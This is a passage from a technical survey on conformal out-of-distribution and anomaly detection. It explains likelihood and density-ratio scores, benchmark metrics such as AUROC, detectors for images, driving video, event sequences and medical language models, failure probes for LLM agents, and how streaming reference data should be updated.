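where q is the density of the foreign source. Li and colleagues stress that p alone says nothing about this ratio. In one of their examples, ordinary values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign values from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The values 3 and −3 have the same density under p. But q is about 55 times p at 3, and about 1/3000 of p at −3, so only the 3 is evidence of the foreign source. Ranking by low density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while ranking by the ratio gives 0.92.

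A better model of p can make detection worse. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian clusters to the features of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a trivial one. Detection steadily improved as the fit got worse.

Density also depends on how one describes the objects, as *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) emphasises. Suppose a source produces squares with sides spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. In terms of side length, every square has the same density. In terms of area a, the same squares have density 1/(2√a), so the largest have the lowest density and look strangest. The ratio q/p does not have this problem, because a change of description multiplies both densities by the same factor.

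Low density is exactly the right score in one case, when foreign inputs are uniformly distributed. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is then the optimal detector, because q is constant and the ratio depends only on p. But a uniform sample of all possible images would consist almost entirely of visual noise, which hardly resembles the letters that reach a digit reader. Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on how the inputs are described, as with the squares.

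### Where the likelihood debate stands

Likelihood remains a weak detector on raw images. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, compared methods on 12 dataset pairs made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The likelihood of a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise, had an average AUROC of 0.584, and the typicality test had an average of 0.701.

Many newer detectors instead measure how accurately a diffusion model restores an image from a noised copy. This can fail in a similar way. Suppose ordinary images lie on two parallel sheets and foreign ones lie halfway between them. With enough noise, the model cannot determine which sheet an image came from, so it restores it to a point in the middle, which is closer to a foreign image than to an ordinary one. Javid and colleagues add a second score, which measures how strongly the model's internal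 features react to small changes in the image, and reach an average of 0.897. With CIFAR-100 as reference and CelebA as foreign, their method reached only 0.544.

Other researchers kept likelihood or typicality but applied them to the features of a pretrained network. According to *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025), likelihood computed this way performs about as well as the best other methods, though its performance still depends on the choice of network. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests whether an image's representation inside a generative model fits the expected distribution. The 2018 result is therefore much stronger evidence against likelihood on raw pixels than against density as a strangeness measure in general.

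### AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% detection

Benchmarks usually compare detectors with two numbers, both computed from a set of ordinary test inputs and a set of foreign ones. One is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the score threshold falls. It equals the share of foreign–ordinary pairs in which the foreign input scores higher.

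Suppose four ordinary images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three foreign images score 4, 5 and 7. The foreign image scores higher in 10 of the 12 foreign-ordinary pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. With the same detector and ordinary images, the AUROC would be 7/12, or 0.58, if the foreign images scored 1.5, 2.5 and 7 instead.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection, often written FPR@TPR95, comes from a single point on the curve. It is the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to detect 95% of the foreign inputs. With only three foreign images, this means detecting all of them. In the first case, a threshold of 4 does so and flags one ordinary image in four. In the second, the threshold has to drop to 1.5, which flags three in four.

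With a conformal threshold, the user fixes the false-alarm rate in advance using only ordinary data, but the detection rate is not guaranteed. Setting a threshold for 95% detection instead requires a sample of the foreign inputs.

Some papers use nearly the same name for a different quantity. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the ordinary inputs, and report the share of foreign inputs it also accepts. This is closer to conformal practice, because it fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% and measures missed detections. With ImageNet as the reference data, they found that detectors using scores based on a classifier's outputs accepted over 60% of the foreign images on average, and so detected fewer than 40%.

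Part of the reason is that such scores measure uncertainty about the label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is unsure which label to choose even though the photographs are ordinary. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.6 when they compared only these photographs with out-of-distribution ones.

### Designing scores and interpreting them

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) argues that conformal prediction can be used to interpret the scores designed in out-of-distribution research. A typical paper on out-of-distribution detection computes a number from the outputs or internal features of a trained neural network and shows that it tends to be higher for out-of-distribution inputs. This number is a strangeness score, and ranking it among the scores of calibration data turns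 it into a p-value, which has the same meaning for every detector.

The ranking also shows how much a result depends on the calibration data. Novello and colleagues used about 530,000 extra SVHN images to form 53 calibration sets of 10,000 each. With each set, they chose a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The rates varied around 10% and closely followed the Beta distribution that theory predicts.

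Benchmark results have the same uncertainty, because they estimate false-alarm rates from a limited number of ordinary test images. Novello and colleagues replace each estimated rate with an upper bound, using Bates and colleagues' correction for unlucky calibration sets, and recompute the AUROC. At the setting used below, the bounds hold for at least 99% of possible test sets. The table shows some results on OpenOOD, a standard collection of benchmarks, for "near" foreign images, which resemble the reference data. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent before and after correction.

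| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 87.68 / 86.56 | 80.42 / 78.93 | 83.30 / 81.85 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 90.70 / 89.69 | 80.25 / 78.79 | 81.75 / 80.27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.72 / 85.49 | 58.79 / 56.85 | 62.51 / 60.68 |

The correction usually lowers scores by a modest one to two points, but Novello and colleagues note that the best methods on such benchmarks often lead by a fraction of a point. On CIFAR-100, for instance, the top two scores on near images are 0.06 points apart.

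However, the correction does not show that such a gap is due to chance. All the scores use the same test images, so an unlucky set affects them similarly and hardly changes their ranking. The correction also covers only the ordinary images, not the limited number of foreign images or the choice of which ones to include. The table suggests that the choice of data matters far more, since the Mahalanobis distance loses about 28 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

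The other metric shows that these detectors are far from practical use. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score has an AUROC above 90%, but at the threshold that detects 95% of the near foreign images, it also flags 34.5% of the ordinary ones, or 36.7% after correction.

The correction is much larger for small data sets. Novello and colleagues also applied it to ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection data sets, with bounds that hold for 95% of test sets. On the small Hepatitis set, the correction lowered an isolation forest's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.54, barely better than chance.

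### Out-of-distribution scores inside prediction sets

Novello and colleagues also did the reverse, using out-of-distribution scores to build prediction sets. Most such scores are computed from the object alone, without a label, so they first made versions that depend on the class, such as the distance to the nearest training image of that class. They calibrated on 2000 CIFAR-10 images and made prediction sets for 8000 others. The guaranteed error rate is the same for every score, so a score is better if it gives smaller sets. The table gives the average number of labels per set, out of ten possible.

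| Score | 0.5% threshold | 1% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | 2.44 | 1.73 | 1.03 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.85 | 1.47 | 1.04 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 2.57 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Gram (correlations between internal features) | 9.57 | 8.34 | 1.89 |

The Mahalanobis distance helped when the permitted error rate was very low, but made no real difference at 5%. The Gram score was nearly useless at low thresholds because it put almost every label in every set. Novello and colleagues present these results as a reason to explore more scores and do not claim that any one is superior.

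The experiment used only ordinary images, so it does not show whether the sets would be empty for foreign ones. The way the scores were combined makes that doubtful. Before calibration, Novello and colleagues converted each object's class scores into shares that add up to one, with the formula

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₁₀))

Adding the same amount to all ten scores leaves these shares unchanged. An object that is 100 units farther from every class therefore gets the same shares, which lose the information about its overall strangeness. A classifier's own probabilities have the same problem. Calibrating the class distances directly would preserve that information.

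### Current benchmark results

Detection has improved quickly on some benchmarks, mainly because of better features. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used DINOv3, a family of large pretrained image networks, without adapting it to the task. Their simplest score was the Mahalanobis distance from the overall average of the reference features. With the largest of three network sizes, this score reached an AUROC of 0.97 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and came close to 1 on most of the other older dataset pairs.

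Harder pairs leave more room for improvement. With ImageNet-200 as the reference data and the largest network, the same score reached 0.865 on SSB-hard and 0.908 on NINCO, two sets of near foreign images. The average was 0.887, compared with 0.797 for the middle-sized network and 0.707 for the smallest. A more elaborate score based on a diffusion model was 0.093 lower with the smallest network but only 0.005 lower with the largest. In Novello and colleagues' table, a version of the Mahalanobis distance on an older network's features scored just 62.5% on near images for ImageNet-200.

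DINOv3 was trained on a huge collection of images, which may include pictures similar to those that are foreign to the reference data. Li and colleagues also found limits to what larger networks can do. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both ordinary and foreign pictures to roughly estimate the best result that any score on those features could reach. With the largest version of DINOv2, an earlier network in the same family, the classifier's AUROC on one difficult pair was still more than five points below perfect.

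Detectors that combine images with text show a similar gap between easy and hard cases. With the full ImageNet as reference data, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached 96.7% on photographs of textures but 84.2% on NINCO. Foreign images that a benchmark's designers label "far" are not always easier to detect, though. *AOE* (2026) reports that the classifier's highest probability, used as the score on CIFAR-100, reached 80.3% on near images and 77.8% on far ones.

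Published figures for the same method can also differ widely. For DDPM-OOD, a reconstruction-based detector, with CIFAR-10 as reference and SVHN as foreign, Barkley and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.390, which is worse than chance, while Javid and colleagues list 0.944. Differences in training or image resizing might explain the gap, but a user could not tell from either number how the detector would perform on new data.

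### What each field lacks without the other

Without conformal calibration, the scores developed in out-of-distribution research rank inputs well but give the user no threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. A high AUROC can also suggest better detection than a practical threshold achieves. If the scores for ordinary and foreign inputs both followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.887 would mean a detection rate of about 53% at a 5% false-alarm rate and 27% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

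Conformal prediction can guarantee a detector's false-alarm rate even when its scores are too poor to detect anything. In Novello and colleagues' comparison, a score based on the size of a network's gradients had an AUROC of 53.8% on near out-of-distribution images for CIFAR-10. To detect 95% of those images, a detector using this score had to flag 95% of the ordinary ones too.

With little extra work, the digit reader could measure distances in a pretrained network's features and turn them into p-values in the usual way. Results on a benchmark of photographs would be a poor guide to how many letters of the alphabet it would catch, so the post office would have to collect some and test it on them.

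## Strangeness scores for images, sensor data and language models

Conformal ranking works the same way on camera frames, sensor readings and questions to a language model as on USPS digits. But simple distances don't make good strangeness scores for these inputs, so researchers train neural networks to produce the scores. A USPS digit has 256 pixels, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a car's camera may deliver 20 such frames a second.

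### Why raw distances fail

A nearest-neighbour score requires the system to store its training data and compare every new input with them. With 8160 stored photographs of the size above, one new frame takes about 1.2 billion subtractions, and 20 frames a second take about 25 billion. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reject nearest-neighbour scores for self-driving cars because they require so much computation. They also reject kernel density estimates, which would have to estimate the density of the data in a space with one dimension for each input value.

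Distances also become less informative as the number of values per image grows. In the earlier example with independent, normally distributed pixels, the distance between two 256-pixel images averages about 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 1. With 150,528 values, the average is about 549 and the standard deviation is still about 1, so an image's nearest neighbour is almost as far away as its farthest. Pixels in real photographs are correlated, which weakens this effect, but much of the distance between two photographs still comes from lighting, background and small camera movements unrelated to the task.

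### Scores from trained networks

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary inputs should rebuild those well and untypical ones badly. The strangeness score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt input. After training, the system needs only the network and the calibration scores. One weakness is that the score sums the squared error over all pixels, so a small but important object contributes little to it.

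Deep support vector data description, or deep SVDD, trains a network φ to map ordinary inputs close to a fixed point c instead of reconstructing them. The score is ‖φ(x) − c‖². The network could do this by mapping every input to c, which would make the score useless. To prevent this, the method removes the constant terms from the network's layers and, before this training starts, sets c to the network's average output.

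Nearest neighbours become usable again if the system compares a network's internal features, perhaps 500 numbers per image, instead of pixels, as in Novello and colleagues' comparison. The network may have been trained on a vast or undisclosed collection, but the conformal test compares a new image only with the calibration images. A flag therefore means that the new image is unlike the calibration images, even if the network was trained on thousands of images like it.

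The energy score uses the classifier's raw outputs f₁ to f_K, one for each of K labels, before their conversion into probabilities:

E = −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Higher energy means a stranger input. Suppose the digit reader gives one image an output of 12 for the label 4 and 2 for every other label, and gives a second image outputs of 4 for the label 4 and −6 for every other label. Both images get a probability of 99.96% for the label 4, but their energies are about −12 and −4. The energies differ because energy depends on the overall level of the outputs, which does not affect the probabilities. However, ordinary classifier training does not control this level directly, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

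### Consistency under transformations

A classifier should give a photograph of a cat the same label after the photograph is tilted slightly. A network trained on tilted versions of ordinary images usually does this for similar images, but may not for images unlike those it trained on. In *iDECODe*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022) therefore score an image's strangeness by measuring how much the network's outputs change when they transform the image.

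In another version, the network predicts which transformation an image has undergone, such as a rotation by 90 degrees, and its error is the score. The network learns which way up cars and horses normally appear, and tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar kinds of image. Rotation would be a poor choice for detecting a letter O, which looks much the same when rotated.

A single transformation gives a noisy score, so iDECODe applies several random ones and adds up the errors. It also draws fresh random transformations for each calibration image, so the calibration scores and the new score come from the same procedure and remain exchangeable. This preserves the usual cap on false alarms.

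The table gives AUROCs in percent with CIFAR-10 as the reference data. The last column uses a classifier's highest probability as the score.

| Foreign images | 1 transformation | 5 | 20 | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.86 | 95.70 | 96.50 | 87.86 |
| LSUN | 79.47 | 85.98 | 87.94 | 89.90 |
| ImageNet | 82.21 | 87.97 | 89.58 | 87.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.60 | 78.04 | 79.92 | 83.13 |
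| Places365 | 96.87 | 99.98 | 99.97 | 83.48 |

More transformations helped on nearly every set, but the simple probability score was still better on LSUN and CIFAR-100. With 20 transformations and a false-alarm rate of 10%, iDECODe detected 97% of the SVHN house numbers and 51% of the CIFAR-100 images. On recordings of everyday sounds, its average AUROC was only 60.1%, compared with 55.3% for the probability score. It reached AUROCs of 95% to 97% on images that an attacker had altered slightly to mislead a classifier, but the attacks were not designed to evade iDECODe as well.

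With one transformation, Kaur and colleagues got practically the same AUROC from the raw score as from its p-value. This is expected, because ranking a score among fixed calibration scores keeps the inputs in the same order, apart from ties.

### Training on synthetic outliers

Since ordinary training does not control the energy, some researchers add artificial outliers during training. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) create these outliers in the network's feature space in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, which takes much less computation than generating whole images. For each class, they find the directions in which the features vary least. They then move from the class average along such a direction until the Mahalanobis distance lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration scores. This range avoids points that would be too hard or too easy to tell from real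 data. An extra term in the training loss pushes the energies of real and synthetic features apart.

Four tasks tested the method on difficult foreign images. In Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each digit has its own colour and the foreign images swap the colours. The Stanford Dogs test uses ten familiar breeds and five new ones, so a Labrador is foreign to a network trained on golden retrievers. In MVTec the foreign images show defective industrial objects, and in the retinopathy test they show eye diseases other than retinopathy. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

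| Task | Energy, ordinary training | Energy, synthetic outliers | Conformal p-values, synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 85.60 | 99.50 | 76.00 |
| Stanford Dogs | 88.35 | 99.55 | 2.40 |
| MVTec | 94.86 | 95.61 | 70.62 |
| Retinopathy | 69.74 | 79.23 | 31.11 |

Synthetic outliers improved the energy score on all four tasks. Its average of 93.47% was slightly better than the 91.97% of NCIS, another method, which uses an image generator. Retinopathy remained difficult, as the detector missed 73% of foreign images at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ones.

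The conformal version gave much worse results. Karzanov and Detyniecki call it exploratory and suggest that the calibration sets for individual classes were too small for Dogs and MVTec. But small calibration sets produce ties, which pull the AUROC towards 50%. An AUROC of 2.4% means that images of new breeds almost always scored as less strange than images of familiar ones, so a score with the wrong sign seems a more likely explanation.

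The training also changes what counts as "unlike the training data". The synthetic outliers lie in directions where ordinary features hardly vary, so they don't train the network to recognize foreign images that differ in other directions. The calibration images influence the training, so their scores cannot be used to compute valid p-values. Karzanov and Detyniecki set aside a second calibration set to compute them.

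### A braking system in the rain

Warnings in a car must arrive within a fraction of a second. Cai and Koutsoukos tested an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. A network used camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and a controller used the estimate to brake. The test car started about 100 metres from the stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h and was supposed to stop 1 to 3 metres short of it.

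The network had trained on 8160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100, and its average error in that range was about half a metre. Heavier rain affected the images but not the road. In one run, the rain setting passed 20 after two seconds, the distance error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car crashed.

The detector used the same 8160 images for training and 2040 others for calibration. Cai and Koutsoukos tried two strangeness scores. One was the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, which can sample several slightly different codes for the same frame and reconstruct the frame from each. The detector computed a p-value for each reconstruction. The other was the distance from a learned centre. This gives only one p-value per frame, so the detector collected the p-values of the last N frames.

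Both versions combined N p-values into a single number:

M = ∫₀¹ (ε p₁^(ε−1)) × … × (ε p_N^(ε−1)) dε

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 1% contributes a factor of 5, one of 25% contributes a factor of 1, and one of 100% contributes a factor of 0.5. The integral averages over all values of ε, which avoids having to choose one. M becomes large when many p-values are small, and averages 1 if the p-values are independent and uniform. The learned-centre version raised an alarm when log M passed a threshold. At each frame, the autoencoder version added log M to a running total, subtracted a constant, and set the total to zero if it was negative.

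The test used 200 drives. The rain stayed at or below 20 in 108 and rose above 20 in the other 92. Both versions detected all 92. The table shows the setting with the fewest false alarms for each N, choosing the shorter delay when settings tied. The delay starts when the rain passes 20.

| Score | N | Drives with false alarms | Average delay | Median run time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 of 108 | 0.99 s | 18.7 ms |
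| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0.93 s | 37.4 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0.92 s | 75.2 ms |
| Learned centre | 5 | 1 of 108 | 1.04 s | 2.2 ms |
| Learned centre | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0.89 s | 2.2 ms |
| Learned centre | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0.66 s | 2.2 ms |

The learned centre with 20 frames detected the rain fastest, but it took 0.66 seconds, in which a car at 95 km/h covers about 17 metres. Part of the delay comes from how the test defines foreign frames. The rain increased by at most half a unit per frame, so a frame just above the limit looked almost the same as one just below it. Cai and Koutsoukos conclude that both versions can run in real time, but the autoencoder with 20 reconstructions took 75 milliseconds, and frames arrived every 50 milliseconds.

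The false-alarm counts are encouraging, but they come from little driving. If every drive lasted about seven seconds, like the one Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail, the 108 drives total less than 13 minutes. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every four or five minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the alarm thresholds by searching for values that gave short delays, apparently on the same drives.

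In a second test, black lines painted on the road misled a network that steered the car directly from camera images. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 attacked drives, of which 69 ended in a crash. The detector could not distinguish dangerous attacks from harmless ones. Every drive contained an attack, so the test gives no false-alarm rate.

### What dependence does to the guarantee

Conformal ranking limits the false-alarm rate for a single frame that is exchangeable with the calibration images. The braking system's alarms, however, depend on M, which has a known distribution only if its p-values are independent. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive frames are correlated, and assume that a short enough window is approximately exchangeable.

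M is calculated as if the autoencoder's p-values were independent, although they all come from the same frame. In one ordinary drive, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign poorly, and the p-values fell together. If ten reconstructions of a frame all get a p-value of 5%, M is about 2100. With independent p-values, M would get this large in at most one ordinary frame in 2100, but in the extreme case where all ten p-values are always equal, it would do so in one ordinary frame in 20.

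A guarantee is still possible if a whole drive counts as one example. The designer could record the highest alarm value in each of 99 ordinary drives, and raise an alarm only when a value in a new drive exceeds all 99. If the drives are exchangeable, at most 1% of ordinary drives then cause a false alarm, however strongly the frames within a drive depend on each other. However, the 99 drives provide only 99 examples, even if they contain 14,000 frames.

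### Familiar classes and new ones

In 2021, *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, by Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, compared changes in how familiar objects look, like those caused by the rain, with other kinds of change. Their autoencoder also predicts the image's label, and rebuilds the image from that label and a code for everything else. An input that doesn't fit its predicted label should therefore get a high score. A second score gives more weight to errors in the pixels that most affect the prediction. The table gives AUROCs for both scores, using the average error over ten reconstructions.

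| Reference data | Foreign data | Plain error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | The same digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| MNIST digits | SVHN house numbers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Six MNIST digits | The other four digits | 0.943 | 0.940 |
| Six SVHN digits | The other four digits | 0.840 | 0.829 |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | The other four classes | 0.692 | 0.683 |
| Gearbox vibrations at low load | Vibrations at high load | 0.682 | 0.674 |

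The detector worked best when the labels were familiar and only the appearance had changed. It did much worse on new classes of photographs, where every prediction must be wrong. The weighted score made almost no difference. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other methods detect new classes better, but point out that theirs uses a small network that can run online.

### Strange sequences of ordinary frames

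A frozen camera sends the same ordinary image repeatedly. Each frame looks normal, so a detector that scores single frames misses the fault. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) found that two such detectors, including the autoencoder version of Cai and Koutsoukos's system, performed poorly on frozen video. Similarly, a car's skid shows only in how the frames follow one another.

CODiT scores a window of frames together. It plays the window backwards, shuffles its frames or doubles its speed, and a network has to identify the change. Frozen video looks the same backwards as forwards, so the network cannot identify the change and its error is high. The method also works on other data, such as the stride times of patients with Parkinson's disease.

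CODiT applies several random transformations, computes a p-value for each and combines them with Fisher's method. Although it draws the transformations independently, the p-values all describe the same window and can be low at the same time. Fisher's method turns five p-values of 5% into a combined value of about 0.09%, which is far too strong if the five repeat the same evidence. The claimed cap on false alarms is therefore doubtful.

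### Event sequences

Server logs and earthquake records are sequences of events at irregular times, in which each event can affect the next, as when an earthquake causes aftershocks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences*, avoid this dependence by testing a whole sequence as one example. Their method, CADES, requires the sequences to be exchangeable with one another, but the events within a sequence can depend on each other in any way.

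CADES first trains a neural network on ordinary sequences to estimate how often each type of event should occur, given the events so far. It then stretches time where the network expects many events and compresses it where the network expects few. If the network is accurate, an ordinary sequence becomes a series of purely random events, with one per unit of time on average. Such a series has two known properties that CADES can check:

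- The events spread evenly over the whole period. If a server stops halfway through, all the events fall in the first half.
- The gaps between events follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so short gaps are common and long ones rare. A machine that sends a signal exactly once per unit of time violates this.

For each property, the strangeness score measures how far the observed distribution is from the expected one. A low score can be suspicious too, because the regular machine spreads its events more evenly than chance would. CADES therefore computes two p-values, one for unusually high scores and one for unusually low ones, and doubles the smaller. It does this for both properties, takes the smaller result and doubles it again. The doubling keeps the false-alarm rate under the cap but makes the smallest possible p-value four times as large, so a 5% threshold needs at least 79 calibration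 sequences instead of 19.

Zhang and colleagues tested CADES on server logs with network faults and on earthquake records from different regions. On records from two of the regions, at a 5% threshold, it detected 95.5% and 98.4% of the foreign sequences, compared with 74.3% and 69.2% for the better of two earlier methods. In a third region, all three methods detected every foreign sequence. On the server logs, the earlier methods raised far more false alarms than the threshold allowed, probably because they ranked new sequences against the ones used to train their network.

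For server logs, the ordinary data are sequences that the operator collects from normal operation, and a flag means that a new sequence differs from them in its timing. Ordinary data are harder to define for a language model.

### Unfamiliar questions to language models

Developers often don't disclose the text they train language models on, so an outsider cannot check whether a question is new to the model. A conformal test needs only a set of calibration questions. A flagged question is unlike those in the set, but the training text may still contain a great deal about its subject.

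Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, tested a strangeness score on two medical language models, EYE-LLaMA for eye diseases and MentaLLaMA for mental health. The score measures how easily a model's answer changes when some of its neurons are switched off. The method finds the 30 most active neurons in one layer, switches them off five at a time and repeats the question each time. A second language model checks whether the answer still means the same. A question counts as strange if the meaning changes after only a few neurons are switched off.

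The method does this in three layers and doubles the average of their p-values, so p-values of 2%, 5% and 8% give a combined p-value of 10%. Unlike Fisher's method, doubling the average is valid no matter how the layers depend on each other. But it doesn't account for dependence between questions. Successive turns of a conversation usually concern the same subject, so false alarms can come in runs.

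With questions about COVID-19 research as foreign inputs, the AUROC was 0.83 for the eye model and 0.95 for the mental-health model. With questions from medical entrance exams, it was 0.91 and 0.96. The test may detect the exam questions' unfamiliar format as well as their unfamiliar subject. They were all multiple choice, and Gupta and colleagues found that answers to multiple-choice questions change more easily even within the eye model's own field.

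In one layer of the eye model, the raw score had an AUROC of 0.53 on the COVID-19 questions but its p-value had an AUROC of 0.77, which is also hard to explain. Ranking cannot cause such an improvement, so the two versions must differ in some other way.

The false-alarm rate stayed under the cap for the eye model but exceeded it at high thresholds for the mental-health model. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to unrepresentative calibration data. Another possible cause is that the method left a layer out of the average when switching off all 30 neurons did not change the answer, which the proof does not cover. Giving those layers a p-value of 100% would have been safer.

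Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such detection for language models had only "started to emerge", and that to their knowledge theirs was the first method with a guarantee. Both models derive from Llama 2, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the test would work today. The test also needs access to the network's neurons, so only the developer could run it on a model whose weights are secret. It can require more than a dozen extra answers per question.

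### Agents that lose their way

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and receives the result of each step before choosing the next. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs inside such a model that it was going to fail. They trained Llama-2-7B to act in two text-based worlds, ScienceWorld for simple experiments and AlfWorld for household chores. In one chore, the agent had to place a roll of paper next to a toilet. It first searched the shelves, then described a nonexistent drawer as containing the paper, and failed the task.

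The conformal score here comes from the final reward, not from the internal state. At each step, the researchers let the agent finish the task several times and take its average final reward as r. They then compute two p-values, one against known successful steps with strangeness 1 − r, and one against known failing steps with strangeness r. A step gets the label "success" if it fits the successful steps and not the failing ones at a 10% threshold, and "failure" in the opposite case. Successful and failing steps each have at most a 10% chance of getting the opposite label.

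They next trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict these labels from the agent's internal state. On ScienceWorld tasks like those in training, the probes were 83% to 100% accurate. On new tasks, they were at least 92% accurate up to step 6, but only 73% to 80% accurate at steps 7 to 9. In AlfWorld, accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%. The AlfWorld samples were probably small, since every figure is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 cases per step.

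"New" in this experiment means absent from the agent's training in these worlds, although Llama 2 had surely read about kitchens and thermometers. The labels also depend on success, so they count an unusual step as a success if it leads to the goal. This is arguably more useful to someone supervising an agent than a warning about every novelty.

The 10% limit applies to the labels, not to the probes' own errors, and it applies to each step separately. If errors at different steps were independent, a fully successful run of ten steps would have up to a 65% chance of at least one false "failure" label. To use a probe as an alarm, a designer could calibrate it on whole runs, as with the drives, by ranking the most worrying score in a new run against the most worrying score from each earlier successful run.

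## Updating the reference data and detecting a changed stream

Most of the detectors for images, event sequences and agents compared new inputs with reference data collected beforehand. An online system keeps collecting data, so each time it flags an input, it must add that input to the reference data, leave it out, or wait until someone has labelled it. This choice affects how the system evaluates all later inputs, and it matters most when the whole stream has changed.

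### Adding, leaving out or waiting

Suppose the digit reader has 99 ordinary reference images and a fixed network that scores strangeness. The post office then switches it to foreign mail whose postcodes contain only letters. Every letter scores higher than every digit, and the system adds each letter to the reference data after judging it. The first letter is the strangest of 100 images, so its p-value is 1%. When the tenth arrives, the reference data already includes nine letters, so at a 5% threshold the system flags the tenth only if it is among the five strangest of 109 images.

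| Letter | Average p-value | Chance of a flag at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 100% |
| 5th | 2.9% | 100% |
| 10th | 5.0% | 50% |
| 20th | 8.8% | 25% |
| 50th | 17.1% | 14% |
| 100th | 25.4% | 9% |

A nearest-neighbour score can lose the signal even sooner, because a second K may already have the first as a close neighbour. Using more neighbours delays this, as with the outliers hidden in StrOUD's data.

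Leaving out every flagged input avoids this problem but narrows the system's notion of normal, just as deleting every suspicious record does. In an online system the effect builds up, because each loss of odd but ordinary digits lowers the cut-off for the next flag. For a 5% threshold, a large reference set and a fixed measure, the false-alarm rate is roughly

1 − 0.95 × g^(−0.05)

where g is the factor by which the total number of images, flagged ones included, has grown. Starting from 1000 reference images, the rate rises from 5% to about 8% after 1000 more ordinary images, 15% after 9000 and 25% after 99,000. It rises much faster if the system periodically replaces its reference data with the latest unflagged images. After ten replacements, it would flag 43% of ordinary digits.

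In *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, Laxhammar and Falkman expect both automatic policies to hurt performance. Having a person check every input would avoid the problem, but the detector is meant to save that work. They suggest that a person label only the flagged inputs, and that the system add everything except confirmed anomalies to the reference data. This keeps unusual but legitimate inputs in the reference data, though foreign inputs that the detector fails to flag still get in.

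A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent scores, limits how long any mistake lasts. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (2017) used one on server and sensor data whose normal behaviour drifts. The method detected anomalies adequately but raised many false alarms. On the Numenta benchmark, where a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, one version scored −34.0. Its score rose to 56.8 when it suppressed repeat alarms for a while after each alarm. A window also discards ordinary data, so if foreign inputs keep arriving for long enough, they will fill it.

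Methods that control the share of false flags in a stream also need clean data. According to *Context-Aware Online Conformal Anomaly Detection with Prediction-Powered Data Acquisition* (2025), they require a continuous supply of fresh examples that somebody has confirmed are normal.

### Detectors for ships and vehicles

Laxhammar and Falkman developed their detectors for surveillance. Laxhammar's thesis, *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications*, mentions that a few analysts monitor the 3000 to 4000 commercial vessels typically in the Baltic Sea. If 3500 ordinary ships each complete a voyage, a 1% threshold produces about 35 false alarms, which analysts can check far more easily than 3500 tracks.

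*Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2011) introduced the basic detector, which scores a track by adding up the distances to its nearest neighbours. It uses a one-way Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on the new track to an old track, so a ship halfway along a familiar route gets a low score.

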